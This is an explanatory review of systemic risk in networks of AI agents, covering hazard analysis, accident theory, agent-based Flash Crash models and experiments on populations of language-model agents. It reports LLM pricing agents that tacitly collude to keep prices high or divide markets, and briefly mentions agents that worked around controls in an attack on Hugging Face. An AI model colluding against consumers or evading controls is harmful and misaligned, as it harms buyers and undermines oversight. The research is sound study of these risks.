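Carlucci and colleagues went further and analysed a whole company. They used public documents to reconstruct a generic AI developer whose coding agent can change the company's own software. One unsafe control action they identified is ordering the agent to stop only after it has produced something harmful. This could happen because the company's decision procedure is slow or because the warning sat in a queue. Testing the model alone would not reveal either flaw, because both are in the design of the organisation.

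The researchers also applied a related method to developers' published safety policies. Four control actions, including pausing or restricting an AI system, had no named person or team to carry them out. The policies identified who could expand a deployment but not who could shrink it. The researchers note that the companies may have such people without naming them in public documents.

A third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), is for harm that builds up while every control works as designed. In the reconstructed company, the same policies set the agent's permissions, the reviewers' duties and the alarm thresholds. Over several months, exceptions to the permissions accumulate, staff remove alarms that seem to catch nothing, and reviewers have more code to check. Each change is reasonable, but the safeguards weaken together and no longer back one another up.

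These are all candidate hazards. FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, but public documents describe how they are supposed to work. Carlucci and colleagues used language models to suggest many of the scenarios, and they did not rank the results because they had no data on how often anything happens. FRAM also assumes that nobody is deliberately working around the controls, so it is of limited use for analysing agents like those that attacked Hugging Face.

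### Are some accidents inevitable?

Even a method that found every hazard would not show whether people could control them. Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems, partly because these systems need two conflicting kinds of organisation. People on the spot must be free to improvise when parts of the system interact unexpectedly, but tight coupling requires strict central control. Perrow doubted that any organisation could have both.

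Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to manage it. They looked at air traffic control, a nuclear power station and the US Navy's aircraft carriers, where jets land at short intervals on a small deck crowded with fuel and weapons. On the carriers they found constant training and several people checking each landing. At busy moments decisions passed to whoever knew most, and even the most junior sailor on deck could stop flights. The psychologist Karl Weick argued that a strong shared culture answers Perrow's dilemma, because people who share the same assumptions can act independently but consistently. This school became known as high-reliability theory.

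Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The weapons seemed to be a favourable case for high reliability theory, since there had been no accidental nuclear war, but he found a series of close calls in the archives. One night during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases, and a wiring fault at Volk Field in Wisconsin turned it into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

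In another case, the Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, as a backup, so that the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the base. In January 1968 a bomber on this duty crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If one had exploded, the radar and the bomber might have gone silent together, as they would have in a Soviet attack. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better, partly because secrecy and the wish to avoid blame had kept the military from learning from its mistakes.

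La Porte objected that his group had described how certain organisations achieve reliability and had never claimed that accidents are always preventable. The evidence is also harder to interpret than Sagan's verdict suggests. At Volk Field, the alarm supports Perrow, while the officer on the runway supports his opponents. Neither theory predicts how often accidents should happen, so neither is easy to disprove. Leveson has criticised both sides for treating reliability as if it were safety. The charger example supports her, because the surge happens only if the equipment of all five companies reliably follows their instructions.

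The carriers' methods depend on people who share a deck, train together and have at least a few seconds to warn each other. A single firm could copy some of this for its own AI agents, but rival firms whose programs interact in a market share no culture or drills, so Perrow's pessimism fits them better. Tight coupling can be changed, though. Starting the chargers in batches over fifteen minutes loosens it, as does any rule that makes programs wait.

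### When nobody owns the network

Someone has to draw the control structure, and someone must be able to change it. The chargers are an easy case because the grid has an operator, and a government could give that operator new powers. The open internet has no equivalent operator.

An outsider can draw the diagram even if the system has no owner. Carlucci and colleagues drew theirs from outside, and the missing controllers were among their most useful findings. An outsider's diagram will have gaps, and it goes out of date when agents open new channels, but it can still show that nobody is responsible for a particular constraint. The harder problem is that there is then nobody to impose the constraints the analysis lists.

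Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, approached the problem in two stages. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, dealt only with agents that a single organisation controls. They identify six kinds of failure:

- One agent's error spreads because the others accept it without checking.
- Agents misread one another's messages, or get stuck in a loop.
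- Agents built on similar models fail on the same input.
- Agents reinforce one another's mistakes until they reach a false consensus.
- An agent acts on wrong assumptions about what another knows or intends.
- Agents pursue goals that are sensible for each of them but produce a poor result overall.

In one invented example, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K" on a bar chart as "105K", and a purchasing agent pays extra for rushed deliveries of materials for 105,000 units. An organisation compares its system with four typical layouts to see which failures deserve most attention. It then tests for those failures in stages, starting with simulations and only gradually exposing the system to real consequences. The report does not cover how severe a failure would be or what to do about it.

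A checklist like this is quicker than STPA, but its users will mostly find the hazards it lists. None of the six entries quite describes the 2 a.m. surge, in which different programs do the same thing because they read the same forecast. The institute's second report, which Reid and colleagues published in 2026, includes it as "correlated decision-making at scale". In their example, many shopping agents all switch to the cheapest seller. The seller raises its price to cope with the demand, and the agents all move on to the next one.

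The more important addition in 2026 is that each remedy comes with a statement of who could apply it. For synchronised behaviour of this kind, the report proposes compulsory delays between a decision and its effect, and monitoring of the whole population of agents, with automatic pauses. It assigns both to whoever runs the shared platform and neither to the firms that deploy the agents. The three settings in the report, applied to the constraints on the chargers, give the following picture:

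| Constraint | One company runs all the chargers | Several companies share a grid operator | No common authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the total change in demand | The company sets it | The operator divides it among the companies | Nobody knows how many companies there are |
| Announce plans in advance | An internal timetable | A condition of connection | Voluntary |
| Build a random delay into each charger | The company's choice | A condition of connection | Works if manufacturers do it |

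The last row shows that some constraints can hold without an owner. If every charger waits for a random time of up to an hour, the 7 gigawatts of demand arrive at about 0.6 gigawatts every five minutes. Nobody has to count the companies unless there are more than 17, when the rise would pass 2 gigawatts in five minutes. Britain's Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 already require new private chargers to apply a random delay, by default of up to ten minutes. In the invented example ten minutes would be too short, because demand would still rise by 3.5 gigawatts in five minutes. The chargers must also support delays of up to thirty minutes, which would reduce the rise to about 1.2 gigawatts.

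Somebody still had to make that rule compulsory, because a company that waits while its rivals take the cheapest electricity is at a disadvantage. Reid and colleagues make the same point about firms that hold back from using any shared resource. Governments can regulate the makers of chargers because the devices are physical goods on sale in their territory. It would be much harder to build a delay into every AI agent, since anyone can assemble an agent from freely available software.

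For open networks, the 2026 report mostly describes what is missing. When a failure spreads through shared infrastructure, no operator can stop it alone. The operators have no forum for planning a joint halt, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for a shutdown. The proposed remedies could work in principle, but for many of them there is little evidence yet from real networks.

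An organisation can also be wrong about which setting it is in. A firm that built every agent in its customer service system may believe it controls the whole network. But if a customer sends an AI agent to ask for a refund, the network contains a controller missing from the firm's diagram. Reid and colleagues warn against this mistake, which anyone using STPA could make in the second step.

### A common language for diagrams

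*Agentology* is an attempt to draw such networks in a standard way. Researchers at Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German institute, introduced it in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*. One type of diagram shows structure. It has different symbols for predictable software, unpredictable software, and people, and different lines for passing on information, two-way communication, and coordination through a change in the environment. A second type shows processes in chronological order, with dashed arrows for feedback and separate levels for individual agents and the system as a whole.

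Agentology diagrams improve on a standard control structure by including a line for coordination through the environment. In a standard control structure, arrows stand for commands and feedback. The five electricity companies exchange neither, so an analyst using one could easily leave out the link between them.

The researchers try the notation on an electricity market in which homes sell solar power and AI agents trade it. An optimistic forecast leads some agents to buy, which raises the price. Other agents buy because the price is rising, trade news reports the rise, and the reports prompt more buying. The researchers class this as unstable because the feedback between the agents and the market only reinforces the rise. The scenario is plausible, but the researchers constructed it, so the diagram records a danger they already had in mind. Agentology has no equivalent of STPA's four kinds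 of unsafe command to help an analyst find a danger nobody has thought of.

It also assumes that systems with similar structures carry similar risks, which would let engineers use a library of diagrams to recognise a dangerous network by its shape. The study's own examples give reason to doubt this. A virus that attacked an electricity network's equipment could black out a region at once, while the same attack on a gas network would leave gas in the pipes. A network's shape also doesn't show its size. The diagram of five companies and one forecast looks the same whether each company controls 200,000 chargers or 2,000, but with 2,000 each, all five together would add only 0.07 gigawatts.

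The two approaches would work better together, combining Agentology's lines for indirect links with STPA's questions about every command. Researchers could test whether the combination finds more hazards than an experienced engineer would by using the method described in the *STPA Handbook*, in which analysts are given a description of a network as it stood before a failure but aren't told what happened. The failure would have to be obscure, because analysts would already know about one as famous as the Flash Crash.

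## Simulating networks of simple agents

An engineer can use hazard analysis to discover that five electricity companies might all switch on their customers' chargers at 2 a.m. To work out what happens on the following nights, as each company reacts to the others, the engineer needs a different tool, such as an agent-based model. This is a computer simulation in which many simple actors follow rules and the modeller observes the overall outcome. Each "agent" is usually a few lines of code, with no language model.

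The modeller chooses the actors, gives each a rule, and puts them in an environment that they read and change, such as a price or a power grid. The modeller also sets when each one acts, which can matter as much as the rule. Suppose five companies all run their chargers at 2 a.m., and each follows a rule to move to the least busy of six night hours, taking the earliest if several tie. If all five decide at once, they move to the same quiet hour and the surge in demand moves with them. If they decide one after another, and each sees the earlier moves, they end up in five different hours.

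The modeller then calibrates the model by setting the numbers in the rules so that the actors, or the system as a whole, resemble real data. Most models involve some randomness, so the modeller runs each version many times and counts how often an outcome occurs. Sensitivity analysis means changing the numbers to find out which ones affect the outcome.

Repeated runs give only a rough estimate of the risk of rare disasters. If none of 100 runs ends in collapse, the true probability could still be 3%, because a 3% risk produces 100 runs without a collapse about one time in twenty.

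### A model of the Flash Crash

The Flash Crash of 2010 suits this method because the exchange had logged every order. Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues simulated the market for the E-mini, the futures contract in which the crash began, in *An agent based model of the E-Mini S&P 500* (2012). In *Effects of Limit Order Book Information Level on Market Stability Metrics* (2014), they described the model in more detail and used it to look for warning signs.

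The model has six types of trader, based on the groups that Kirilenko and colleagues found in the trade log. Fundamental buyers and fundamental sellers build up a position in one direction. Market makers offer to buy and to sell at the same time. Opportunistic traders trade on where they expect the price to go but keep their positions small. The other two types are small traders, who seldom trade, and high-frequency traders.

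| Trader type | Number | Average time between orders | Most contracts held | Simulated share of volume | Actual share of volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6,880 | 2 hours | No limit | 1% | 1% |
| Fundamental buyers | 1,268 | 1 minute | No limit | 10% | 9% |
| Fundamental sellers | 1,276 | 1 minute | No limit | 10% | 9% |
| Market makers | 176 | 20 seconds | 120 | 10% | 10% |
| Opportunistic | 5,808 | 2 minutes | 120 | 31% | 33% |
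| High-frequency | 16 | 0.35 seconds | 3,000 | 38% | 38% |

All of them are "zero-intelligence" traders, which don't forecast, learn or plan. Each trader acts at random times, at an average rate set by its type. It cancels its previous order if that is still waiting, then draws the size and price of a new one at random from the distribution of orders that real traders of its type placed between 3 and 6 May 2010. The simulated exchange matches orders as the real one does, by best price and then by time of arrival.

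Two rules make the traders slightly less random. A trader that holds more than half its limit becomes less likely to buy:

chance of buying = 1 − (contracts held ÷ limit)

A market maker with 90 contracts and a limit of 120 therefore buys only 25% of the time. The same idea applies in reverse to a trader that has sold too much. High-frequency traders well inside their limits follow the balance of waiting orders:

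chance of buying = B ÷ (B + S)

Here B is the number of contracts others want to buy at the best buying price, and S is the number on offer at the best selling price. If B is 300 and S is 100, the trader buys 75% of the time. When buyers disappear, B shrinks and the fastest traders switch to selling.

Traders in the model also withdraw when prices fall. Automated traders begin to withdraw once the price is 24 ticks (the smallest price steps) below its recent average, and fundamental traders do so once it is 70 ticks from where it started the day. If the price drops 1.3% in a second, the exchange pauses trading.

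Hayes, Paddrik and colleagues (2012) explain in *Agent Based Model of the E-Mini Future* why they keep their simulated traders simple. If the traders could learn, nobody could tell whether a result came from their interaction or from the learning method. Results from simple traders can still be misleading. The review *Econophysics* (2009) recounts how Gode and Sunder introduced the term "zero-intelligence" in 1993, in an experiment meant to show that the rules of an auction can make a market efficient even if the traders act at random. Cliff and Bruten replied that the convergence of prices to their theoretical level might be an artefact of the model.

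The table's last two columns match closely partly because Paddrik and colleagues took order sizes and arrival rates from the same market they compared the results with. The match therefore mainly shows that they programmed the traders correctly. Price movements are a better check because they were not put into the model directly. The simulated prices reproduced several statistical regularities of real markets, such as the tendency of large moves to cluster.

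### When the simulated crash disappears

To cause a crash, Paddrik and colleagues added a seller that works like the mutual fund's program. They ran the simulation 2,000 times, which took 23 hours on one ordinary processor, and varied only the share of recent volume that the seller sells, from 0% to the real program's 9%. The probability of a crash rose rapidly above about 4%, so a slower version of the program would probably have done no harm in the simulated market.

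The risk of a crash depends on how often the seller places an order as well as on the share. Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge (2018), in *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk*, rebuilt the model and also varied the time between orders, which Paddrik's team had not done. They ran each of 77 combinations of order size and interval 100 times, and counted a crash whenever the price fell more than 5% within five minutes. At any order size they tested, longer intervals made a crash less likely. For each interval, there was also a critical order size below which crashes almost never happened.

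In this model, two sellers with the same settings are exactly equivalent to one seller that trades twice as often. A program that is safe when one firm uses it can therefore crash the market when a second firm installs a copy. Neither firm would find the problem by simulating its own program alone.

Paulin and colleagues took the 9% share from the historical record but had no figure for the interval, so they chose ten seconds after seeing which values produced crashes. That choice is reasonable for studying crashes, but it means the model can't be used as evidence that the real program was fast enough to cause one.

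They then connected many such markets through investment funds that hold several assets and borrow to buy them. Suppose a fund has $10 million of its own and borrows $40 million, so its leverage (debt divided by its own capital) is 4. If its assets lose 5%, it has $7.5 million left against the same debt, and its leverage rises to 5.3. In the simulation, a bank demands that a fund cut its debt once its leverage has risen by a set proportion. At the most lenient setting, 20%, this fund would reach that point after its assets fell 3.3%. It would then sell some of everything it owns, including assets that had nothing to do with the original crash, pushing down prices for other funds.

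When many funds crowded into the same assets, dividing each fund's money among more of them could make a crash spread either faster or slower, depending on how diversified the funds already were. Under some conditions, greater overlap between the funds' holdings made the system more stable, which surprised the researchers.

### Sufficient to cause a crash

According to the abstract of the 2012 paper, its experiments "confirm the leading hypothesis" for the cause of the Flash Crash. This is too strong, because they show that a large, insensitive seller is sufficient to crash a market populated by traders of this kind, but a different mechanism may have caused the Flash Crash itself. The result was still worth establishing, since one could have doubted that such a simple mechanism would be enough.

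The 2,000 runs don't establish what else was necessary in the model, because the number and behaviour of the other traders were the same in every run. Testing whether the sixteen high-frequency traders mattered would require removing them, keeping the seller, and repeating the runs.

Flash crashes can also arise without a large seller. Platt and Gebbie (2016), in *Can Agent-Based Models Probe Market Microstructure?*, discuss a model in which they arise from the interaction of fast and slow traders. Its designers changed the number of fast traders to measure their effect. When Platt and Gebbie tried to estimate that number from price data, they found that the data did not determine it, even though the model reproduced several regularities of real markets. In a simpler case, sixteen traders who each sell 200 contracts move the price as much as thirty-two who each sell 100, so we can't infer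 the number of traders from the price.

Even the two versions of Paddrik's model differ, though the market crashes in both. The 2014 paper lists 5,808 opportunistic traders and lets a high-frequency trader hold up to 3,000 contracts, while the rebuild has 1,600 opportunistic traders and a limit of 120 contracts.

The 2014 model and the rebuild also differ in which traders withdraw. The automated traders in the 2014 paper appear, from its appendix, to be the market makers and high-frequency traders combined. If the sixteen high-frequency traders withdraw when prices fall, that is hard to reconcile with Kirilenko and colleagues' finding that real high-frequency traders hardly changed their behaviour. In the rebuild, market makers and fundamental traders respond to one-sided selling, but high-frequency traders respond only to the balance of waiting orders, which seems closer to the evidence.

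A model can mislead regulators who use it to test a new rule if its simulated traders don't adapt to that rule. Hayes and colleagues simulated a ban on cancelling or changing an order until it had been in the market for a minimum time, which they raised in steps to 1.25 seconds. Prices became steadier, and the gap between the best buying and selling prices narrowed slightly. Trading firms had predicted that the gap would widen because they would protect themselves by placing orders further from the best price. But the simulated traders kept placing orders as before, so the widening the firms predicted could not occur in the model. The researchers acknowledge that real traders would most likely adapt. They also say that such models can't accurately predict quantities such as volatility, and claim only that the models can show the shape of a trade-off.

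### Making the tests harder

One remedy is to require a model to match several regularities at once. Paulin and colleagues checked that extreme price changes were more common than under a bell curve, that changes over longer periods came closer to a bell curve, that one price change did little to predict the direction of the next, and that calm and turbulent periods persisted. The model passed these four tests, but Paddrik's original version failed a fifth because its traders placed every order within ten ticks of the current price, whereas some orders in real markets wait very far from it. As a result, the simulated price fell too gently. When Paulin and colleagues let small traders place orders up to a thousand ticks away, the price fell more steeply, as the real one had.

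This is the method at its best, because a mismatch in ordinary trading exposed a flaw in the simulated crash. In the one mismatch that remains, the real market stayed turbulent long after the crash, while the simulated one calmed down at once because its traders don't remember it.

The common regularities are too easy to match, however. *Deep Calibration of Market Simulations using Neural Density Estimators and Embedding Networks* (2023) fits two models, one with random traders and one that adds traders who follow trends or estimate what an asset is worth. Even the random traders can reproduce regularities of real prices, so a modeller who wants to choose between rules needs data on what each group of traders did. Usually only the exchange and its regulator have that data. Paddrik's team had it but could not publish the order patterns, which would have exposed the firms' strategies, so outsiders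 can ask for the code but can't check the calibration.

A model should also predict data that were not used to build it. Paddrik and colleagues came close in 2014. They used simulated crashes to choose a combination of warning signs, then tested it on records of the Flash Crash and of a sudden $4 fall in crude oil prices in September 2012. In both, the signal rose more than a minute before the worst phase. The oil crash is the more convincing test, because the behaviour of the model's traders was based partly on data from the day of the Flash Crash. But two successes are few, and they support the warning signs more than the theory of what caused either crash.

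Days without a crash are just as useful for testing a model. According to the 2014 paper, the selling program had run before with no known harm. A model in which the market crashes whenever the program sells 9% of volume would wrongly predict crashes on those days. It needs a further condition, perhaps the nervous mood of 6 May, to distinguish them from the day of the crash.

Rival models are most useful where their predictions differ. *High-Frequency Financial Market Simulation and Flash Crash Scenarios Analysis* (Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues, 2022) simulates the same market and relates the size of the crash to the seller's share of volume, the limits on market makers' holdings and the frequency of trading. At the Bank of England, Kårvik, Noss and colleagues (2018) built a model in *The deeds of speed* to examine the role of high-frequency traders. If a crash requires a large seller, account-level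 records of small crashes should usually show one, but if fast traders can crash a market unaided, many of those records should show none. Small crashes happen often, so researchers could test this without waiting for another trillion-dollar fall, but they would need to obtain the records.

### Forecasting an economy

The strongest evidence that agent-based models can forecast comes from economics. Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023), in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, simulated Austria's economy with millions of actors across every sector. They set up the model using national accounts, census data, business records and tables of what each industry buys from the others.

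Poledna and colleagues compared their agent-based model's forecasts with those of two standard kinds of model. A vector autoregression (VAR) is a statistical model that predicts several economic series from their own recent values. A dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, which many central banks use, derives the path of the economy from the decisions of households and firms that plan ahead. The comparison was "out of sample", meaning that each model forecast data that had not been used to fit it. They describe theirs as the first agent-based model that can compete with both.

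"Can compete" is a more cautious claim than the one in a working paper by Poledna, Miess and Hommes (2020), where they wrote that the model could "in the long run significantly outperform" the benchmarks. The abstract of the published version drops the stronger claim. Matching the benchmarks is still an achievement for a method whose users had long settled for reproducing general patterns. Others are now building on the model. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024), for example, adds a housing market.

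A model's accuracy in ordinary years is weak evidence of how well it will forecast a collapse. Suppose two models forecast growth in 40 quarters. In each of 39 ordinary quarters, model A is wrong by 0.5 percentage points and model B by 0.6. In the remaining quarter the economy slumps, and A is wrong by 10 points and B by 5. A is more accurate if the test covers only the ordinary quarters, but over all 40 its root-mean-square error, a kind of average that penalises large misses, is 1.7 points, compared with 1.0 for B.

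Most of the information about where a system breaks comes from observations near the breaking point. In Paddrik's market, a seller with a 2% or 3% share usually does no harm. A researcher with data only from days with such sellers could not distinguish a threshold at 4% from one at 8%, however many days the data covered.

In *Forecasting economic crises*, Hommes and Poledna take on this harder task with a model of the euro area. They argue that standard models miss crises because economists usually solve them by assuming that the economy stays near its normal state, which suppresses the feedback loops through which crises grow. An agent-based model doesn't require that assumption, which is a good reason to expect better results in a crisis. But their three test cases, the Great Recession, the euro debt crisis and COVID-19, were all in the past, so knowledge of what happened may have influenced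 the choice of rules. A forecast published before the next crisis would be much better evidence.

Poledna and colleagues also used the Austrian model to estimate the effects of lockdowns, starting from a known shock and working out its consequences. This may be the more realistic aim for networks of algorithms, since an operator could ask what would happen if a particular supplier failed, without having to predict the failure.

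### Language models as simulated people

Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models to control the people or firms in a simulation. The modeller describes a character and a situation in words, and the model generates the character's actions. This is attractive because a simulated shopkeeper can read a news report, haggle with a supplier or react to an event that no programmer wrote a rule for. Researchers have simulated epidemics, social media and the world wars in this way.

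Using language models as the agents costs much more. At one thirty-second of its real size, the scale Hayes and colleagues used, the market in the table needs about 4.6 decisions per simulated second. A run of 5,000 seconds, the length Paulin and colleagues chose, takes about 23,000 decisions, and 2,000 runs take 46 million. If each decision were a language model call costing a tenth of a cent, the experiment that occupied one processor for a day would cost about $46,000. Researchers on a budget will be tempted to do fewer runs and less sensitivity analysis, although a model with more components needs more of both.

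The rules also become harder to inspect. Paddrik's market maker has a limit of 120 contracts that anyone can change to 240. A language model told to "avoid large positions" has no such number, and it may behave differently if told to "manage risk carefully" or if the supplier updates the model. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that researchers should not base scientific claims on such simulations until they have checked that the results are robust. This would mean repeating the simulation with reworded prompts and other models, and reporting which conclusions still hold.

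*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews this work critically. The title of the 2026 journal version calls validation "the central challenge". Fluent behaviour makes the problem worse, because a simulated trader who explains his panic in good English seems more realistic than one who draws a number at random, whether or not real traders panic at that price.

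Held-out prediction, the best of the usual remedies, is also less reliable here. A language model's training data probably includes accounts of the Flash Crash, so a simulated market maker that withdraws at 2:45 p.m. may be reproducing the regulators' findings. Simulations of the world wars have the same problem. A fairer test would use events from after the training data ends, or private records that could not have been included in it.

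A simulated crowd may also be too uniform if one language model runs every agent. Different models share many of their mistakes, and copies of a single model are likely to share more. If a thousand simulated savers all withdraw their money on the same morning, it may be because they all run on the same model. A modeller could give them different characters, but would need data on real savers to know how much they should vary.

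Language models can help in less risky ways than acting as the simulated agents. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) surveys their uses at every stage of a modelling project. For example, a language model can turn an expert's description into code, producing rules that a person can read and test before any simulation starts. This seems the better use for simulating pricing programs or car chargers, because the real actors follow fixed rules and a language model acting in their place would add behaviour they don't have. Using language models as the simulated agents makes more sense when the real actors are AI agents, since both can then run on the same models.

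## Experiments with populations of AI agents

When a network is made up of AI agents, a researcher can study the agents themselves instead of writing rules that imitate them. The researcher puts several agents in a shared environment, such as a market or a message board, changes one condition while keeping the others fixed, and measures what the group does. The condition may be a rule of interaction (such as who sees whose messages), the number of agents, or the mix of language models they run on. The researcher has to run each version many times because a language model can respond differently to the same situation.

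### Linking local rules to group outcomes

Researchers already had lists of possible failures, such as the one by Hammond and colleagues, and reports of agents that colluded or copied one another. Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues argue in *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) that neither is enough. A list doesn't show what produces a failure, and observations of a complicated system mix many causes. They want researchers to state the local conditions that they expect to produce a group outcome, and then check whether those conditions do. The main conditions to control are:

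- who can address whom, and in what form;
- which outputs each agent can see, and after what delay;
- whether the agents act at once or in turn, and in what order;
- what each agent remembers;
- the tools and scoring rules in the environment.

Whoever builds a platform for agents chooses conditions such as the order of turns, and can change any that are found to cause a problem. If a group stops converging on one option when the experimenter shuffles the order of turns, the order was part of the cause, and if the group still converges, it probably wasn't. The experimenter can then test remedies in the same environment and compare the results with data from real deployments.

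Pierucci and colleagues set three tests for an explanation. First, the stated rules must produce the outcome. Second, they must do so through an identifiable process, not because the modeller built the outcome in. Third, real-world evidence must support that process. The first test is the easiest to pass, and as with the simulated Flash Crash, passing it shows only that the rules are sufficient to produce the outcome.

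In one experiment, agents repeatedly browsed a news feed of 48 items, shown in a new random order each time, and endorsed items. In some versions they saw no likes, while in others they saw likes that had accumulated or that the experimenters had planted. The agents chose almost entirely from the first few positions. Among items in those positions, visible likes made an item more likely to be chosen, but many likes had no more effect than a few.

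The researchers present this as a mechanism of herding, in which agents converge on the same items, but because the order was random, the experiment doesn't fully test that claim. Each item has a 3 in 48 chance, about 6%, of landing in the top three, so agents that always choose from the top three will scatter their choices. They will converge only if they all see the same order, as they would on a platform that ranks its feed. Repeating the experiment with one shared ranking would complete the test. The full manuscript is unpublished, so outsiders can't yet check the details.

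Agents in a simulated market showed a similar preference for whatever came first. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes an environment, built mainly at Microsoft, in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. Agents can search, send and collect messages, propose orders and pay. The customers are invented, as are the businesses, which are Mexican restaurants and building contractors.

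When the search function was ideal, the most capable models came close to the best possible result for customers, but results got much worse as the market grew. Every model tested had a severe bias towards the first proposal it received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer, so businesses in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from improving their food.

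That factor may be specific to this market. None of the five actions is a review or a refund, so a quick but poor restaurant doesn't damage its reputation. The experiment also suggests a next test, in which the marketplace could hold all proposals until a deadline and show them in random order. If agents favour whoever answers first, the delay should remove the advantage of speed. If they favour the top of a list, as in the news feed, the advantage would go to a random business each time.

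### Conventions, and minorities that overturn them

A group of agents can also acquire a preference that its members don't show when tested alone, as Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli found in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; journal version 2025). Their program repeatedly picks two agents at random from a population of 24, and each names a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent sees its last five encounters but doesn't know it belongs to a group.

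Populations nevertheless settled on a single letter, within about fifteen rounds for three of the four models. The researchers ran 40 populations on each of two models, 27 on the third and 20 on the fourth. The populations settled on some letters more often than others.

To find out why, they cut the list to two letters, Q and M. Agents with no history chose each about half the time. With Llama 3.1, a preference for M appeared only at the third encounter. After failing to match twice, an agent that had tried Q then M went back to Q 45% of the time, while one that had tried M then Q went back to M 85% of the time. Over many encounters, this asymmetry tips the whole population towards M. Testing one agent with each possible short history would reveal the asymmetry, but testing it only with an empty memory would not.

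The researchers then took populations that already agreed on one letter and added agents that always used the other. In comparable experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to convert the rest. Among the language models, the share needed ranged from 2% with Llama 3 to 67% with Llama 2, and also depended on which letter the majority used. With Llama 3.1, populations that had settled on the less favoured letter switched without any committed agents.

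These shares aren't strictly comparable. The Llama 3 test used 48 agents, so its 2% is a single agent, and each agent remembered three encounters. The tests of the other models used 24 agents that remembered five. In those tests, a minority also had to succeed within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded given more time.

Critics objected that nobody can distinguish such behaviour from data leakage, meaning that the models' training texts may have included the game and its outcome. In *Reply to “Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage”* (2025), Ashery's team points to the collective bias and the tipping points. The bias is a good answer, since it's hard to see which text would have taught a model that M beats Q. The tipping points also look unlike recall, because they vary widely, and a model repeating the published result for people would presumably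 tip at around 25%. But that variation also makes it hard to accept the reply's statement that they match predictions from human experiments.

### Sellers that avoid a price war

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two agents in charge of rival firms in a simulated market. In each period the agents set their prices, then saw both prices and their own sales. Their instructions told them in everyday language to maximise long-term profit and didn't mention collusion. The agents couldn't communicate except through prices, and neither was told that its rival was a program. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, where neither firm could earn more in a single period by changing only its own price.

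Two versions of the instructions differed in only a few lines. One repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, and the other mentioned that a lower price can sell more units. Both led to high prices, but profits under the first came close to what a monopolist owning both firms would earn.

Concern for the long term can keep prices high. Suppose each of two firms earns $100 a week at the high price and $60 at the competitive one. A firm that undercuts its rival earns $150 for one week, but the rival retaliates and both then earn $60 a week. Undercutting therefore earns the firm more than keeping its price high over two weeks ($210 compared with $200), but less over three ($270 compared with $300).

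The agents' written reasoning often mentioned price wars. To test whether this affected their prices, the researchers rewound a run to a chosen point, replaced the agent's latest reasoning with a passage from another run that advised against a price war, and let the run continue. Prices were substantially higher than without the replacement. Inserting reasoning about undercutting lowered them. This is the clearest causal evidence in any of these experiments, because everything else in the situation was identical. The researchers leave open what in a model's training makes it wary of price wars.

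The August 2026 version reports that the high prices persist with random noise, unequal demand and firms that use different pricing algorithms. They also persist with GPT-5.2, a much newer model than the original ones. The main experiment still has only two sellers and artificial demand. Economists generally expect collusion to be harder with more sellers, since each has more customers to win by undercutting.

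In an experiment by a different team, language models acting as firms sold several products and divided the market between them without communicating directly. *Institutional AI* (2026) set out to replicate that experiment. In a paper that shares an author with *Institutional AI*, Pierucci and colleagues say the work shows that a ban on collusion in the agents' instructions may fail, while an outside system that enforces the rules during the run can reduce collusion.

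### How errors grow in a team

Agents that work for the same principal can still pass mistakes to one another. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six tests of practical work, including financial analysis and software repair:

- In an independent team, agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
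- In a centralised team, an orchestrator hands out the work and checks what comes back.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate with one another.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct contact between the agents.

The researchers used nine models from three companies and gave each team roughly the same computing budget as a single agent. They report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by a factor of 4.4. These "trace-level" factors are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. The table lists them beside the share of tasks each structure solved. Its last column uses those shares to compare each structure's failure rate with that of a single agent.

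| Structure | Trace-level factor | Tasks solved | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

A team could not have failed 17 times as often as a single agent that already failed 53% of the time. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a more general limit. If each of n independent agents errs with probability p, and one error spoils the result, the team fails with probability

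1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which is never more than n × p. The team therefore fails at most n times as often as one agent, and no team in the study had more than nine members.

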